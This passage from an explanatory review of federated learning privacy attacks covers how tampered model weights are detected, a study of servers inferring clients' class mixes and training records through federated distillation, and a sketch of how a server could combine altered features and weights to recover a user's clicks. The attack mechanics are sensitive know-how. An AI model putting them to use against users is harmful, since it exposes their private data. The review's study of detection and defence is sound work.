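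If the architecture is unchanged, a user has to inspect the weights to detect tampering. A convolutional filter that passes a picture through unchanged has one large entry and the rest near zero, which a user can look for. The usual quick test examines only the first convolutional layer, where *ARES* has random weights, but examining the later layers should catch it. The attack by Diana and colleagues also leaves a visible pattern, because all the units' weights must point in the same direction for its cuts to be parallel.

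Another check measures whether one example's gradient dominates the batch. It easily detects an attack called Fishing, which magnifies the gradient of one chosen example and raises the score from 0.027 to infinity. But Wang and Li found that it misses attacks that spread many examples across different units. In their test of one such attack, the scores stayed close to 0, below the warning level of 1.

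The hardest attack to detect is SEER, which trains the altered weights instead of setting them by hand. It can extract one picture from a batch of 512 while the weights and gradients look normal. Wang and Li explain that it relies on batch normalisation, which rescales each picture's values using the whole batch. This creates differences between pictures that the attack can exploit. Many newer models normalise each picture separately, and ordinary training over several steps overwrites the altered weights. These are good reasons to doubt that SEER would work in many current systems, but it would still be hard to detect where it did work.

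Wang and Li also propose a general test that a user can run before training. The user's device takes five practice steps on 128 examples and checks for abnormal changes in the layers that attacks usually target. The test took less than a second on a desktop computer with a high-end graphics card, so it would probably take longer on a phone.

The evidence for this test is limited. Wang and Li report detection figures for only one attack, Fishing, on one model. The abnormality score reached about 10¹¹, compared with less than 4,000 during normal training. But the older gradient check also detects Fishing, and Wang and Li give no figures for SEER, the attack for which a new test is most needed. They also don't report how often the test would wrongly reject models from an honest server.

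### Predictions on public data instead of gradients

In federated distillation, each client trains a private model on its own data. The server picks some public samples, and every client returns its model's predictions for them. The server combines the predictions and sends them back, and the clients train their models to match them. The clients can use different kinds of model because they never share weights.

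In *Unveiling Client Privacy Leakage from Public Dataset Usage in Federated Distillation*, Shi, Ouyang and Wang (2025) studied what a server could learn from those predictions. They call their server honest-but-curious because choosing the public samples is part of its normal role. They tested three systems. In FedMD, clients first train on the public data if it has labels. DS-FL combines predictions in a way meant to help when clients have very different data. Cronus limits the effect of unusual values when it combines predictions, and its clients send probabilities instead of the model's raw scores.

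The server first tries to estimate how common each class is in a client's private data. It selects equal numbers of public samples from each class and averages the client's predicted probabilities:

p̂ = (1/n) Σ softmax(z(x))

Here n is the number of samples, z(x) is the client's raw scores for sample x, and softmax turns them into probabilities. The estimate works because models tend to overpredict classes that were common in training. A model that Shi and colleagues trained mostly on cats and trucks gave horse pictures an average probability of 22% for cat and 7% for truck. The estimate would reveal nothing about a perfectly accurate and confident model's training data, because the model's average probability over a balanced sample would be the same for every class.

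The balance of classes in the public data matters in principle. Suppose a client's data is 80% cats and 20% dogs, and its model gives "cat" a probability of 95% for cats and 55% for dogs. Averaging these probabilities over a public sample with equal numbers of cats and dogs gives an estimate of 75% cats. If the sample were 90% dogs, the estimate would fall to 59% unless the server corrected for the imbalance.

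The server can also test whether a client trained on a record the server already has. It adds the record to the public samples and compares the client's confidence in the correct label with the confidence of reference models that didn't train on the record. For example, if the reference models averaged around 70%, a confidence of 98% would suggest that the client trained on it.

Shi and colleagues used two kinds of reference model. The kind that takes less computation comes from other clients whose estimated class mixes are similar to the target client's. When clients' data differs too much for this, the server trains 32 student models to imitate the target client's predictions on other public samples. The students copy the client's general behaviour but not all of the extra confidence that comes from having trained on the record.

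The results below are for CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. The first three rows give the error in the estimated class mix as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect estimate. The other rows give the share of training records the server identified while wrongly flagging 1% of other records.

| Measure and spread of classes | FedMD | DS-FL | Cronus |
|---|---|---|---|
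| Class-mix error, nearly even | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Class-mix error, uneven | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Class-mix error, very uneven | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Records found using other clients, nearly even | 22% | 22% | 20% |
| Records found using students, nearly even | 21% | 36% | 33% |
| Records found using students, very uneven | 10% | 13% | 7% |

Shi and colleagues compare the attack's class-mix errors with those of random guesses, which are 0.42 for nearly even data and 1.93 for very uneven data. Random guessing is a weak baseline for nearly even data, because a rough calculation suggests that a server could get an error of about 0.05 by assuming that every class was equally common. The attack did better than that on CIFAR-10, but not when the public samples came from a different collection, CIFAR-100, where its error was between 0.05 and 0.07. The results for uneven data are more convincing,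 and an uneven mix also reveals more about a client.

Membership inference also varied a lot between datasets. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, the version using other clients found only 1.6 to 3.2% of training records, compared with 1% for random flagging. Even when the attack finds 22%, most of the records it flags can be false matches. If one candidate record in 100 were in the client's data, the server would flag about 22 true records and 99 false ones out of every 10,000 candidates.

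Adding noise during the client's training weakened the membership attack but made the model much less accurate. In DS-FL, the smallest amount of noise tested reduced the share of records found from 15.8% to 2.9% and lowered the model's accuracy from 59% to 49%. It also raised the error in the attack's estimate of the class mix from 0.03 to 0.07. The classes were nearly even in this test, so that estimate was no better than assuming equal classes.

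### Whether selecting the public data helps

Shi and colleagues did not separately measure the benefit of choosing balanced classes. Their method specifies a balanced sample, but their experiments drew public samples at random. On CIFAR-10, this makes little difference, because a random 5,000 of the 10,000 public pictures would include about 500 from each class. They would have to test a deliberately unbalanced sample as well to measure the value of selection. They varied only the sample size. Doubling it to 10,000 reduced the class-mix error from 0.10 to 0.07 and raised the share of records found from 29% to 32%.

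There is better evidence that asking about a specific record helps. In the main experiment, the attack found 20 to 22% of records using the clients' real predictions for the target record. When clients withheld those predictions and the server had to estimate them from others, the attack found 4 to 5%. This suggests that most of its success came from being able to include the target record in the public data, although the estimation methods were simple and a better one might narrow the gap.

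### How the attacks compare

| | Feature manipulation | Weight manipulation | Choosing public data |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is secret | Responses to known items | Users' own records and labels | Class mix and membership of known records |
| What the server controls | Item features | Model weights, sometimes the architecture | Which public samples clients predict |
| What the server receives | Gradients or new weights | Gradients or new weights | Predictions |
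| Model structure needed | Training the server can simulate smoothly | Usually a fully connected layer with ReLU | Any model that gives class probabilities |
| Can users compare notes? | Difficult when they see different items | Yes, because they should have the same model | Yes, because they get the same samples |

Pham and colleagues point out that weight manipulation usually depends on particular parts of a model, while their method only needs training that varies smoothly with the interactions. The claim about their method is less true of zeroing, which works best on first-layer weights.

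Pham and colleagues also note that users could jointly choose the starting model and check the combined result of every round. The server could then alter the model only if it controlled enough fake users. Without such an agreement, users who compare their copies of the model can detect only differences between those copies. If the server sends everyone the same altered model, each user has to inspect the model itself, just as they would have to inspect false features that were the same for everyone.

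Comparing what the server sends them would help clients least in federated distillation, because a balanced set of public samples looks like good practice and an added target record looks like any other sample. The client that owns the record might recognise it, but withholding its prediction on that record would weaken the attack without stopping it.

### Combining altered features with altered weights

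Pham and colleagues suggested that combining feature and weight manipulation might produce a better attack, but left this for future work. Nobody appears to have published such a combination. *ARES* combined two methods of altering the model. *Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside* (2025) studied dishonest users who send harmful updates to slow the model's training and then try to reconstruct other users' data. Of the three kinds of harmful update tested, those with reversed signs tended to give the most accurate reconstructions. This suggests that tampering with training can make ordinary inversion easier, but the study involved neither item features nor a dishonest server.

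Altering the starting weights would add nothing for a linear model trained in one step under squared loss, but it could help the server with a neural network. The server could give the hidden units staggered biases, as Diana and colleagues did. Because it knows every item's features, it could calculate where each item falls instead of searching over many rounds. If one unit were active only for film A and the next only for films A and B, subtracting the first unit's bias gradient from the second's would isolate film B's coefficient, which reveals whether the user clicked on it. The server could also alter the features to space the films far enough apart to make the calculation reliable.

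The small step size that Diana and colleagues propose might also help the server in search ranking. Reducing the step size from 0.1 to 0.001 would make the update almost linear in the clicks, as dividing every feature by ten would, without the server changing the features or the weights. But if the phone added a fixed amount of noise to its new weights, the noise would hide the smaller changes more easily.
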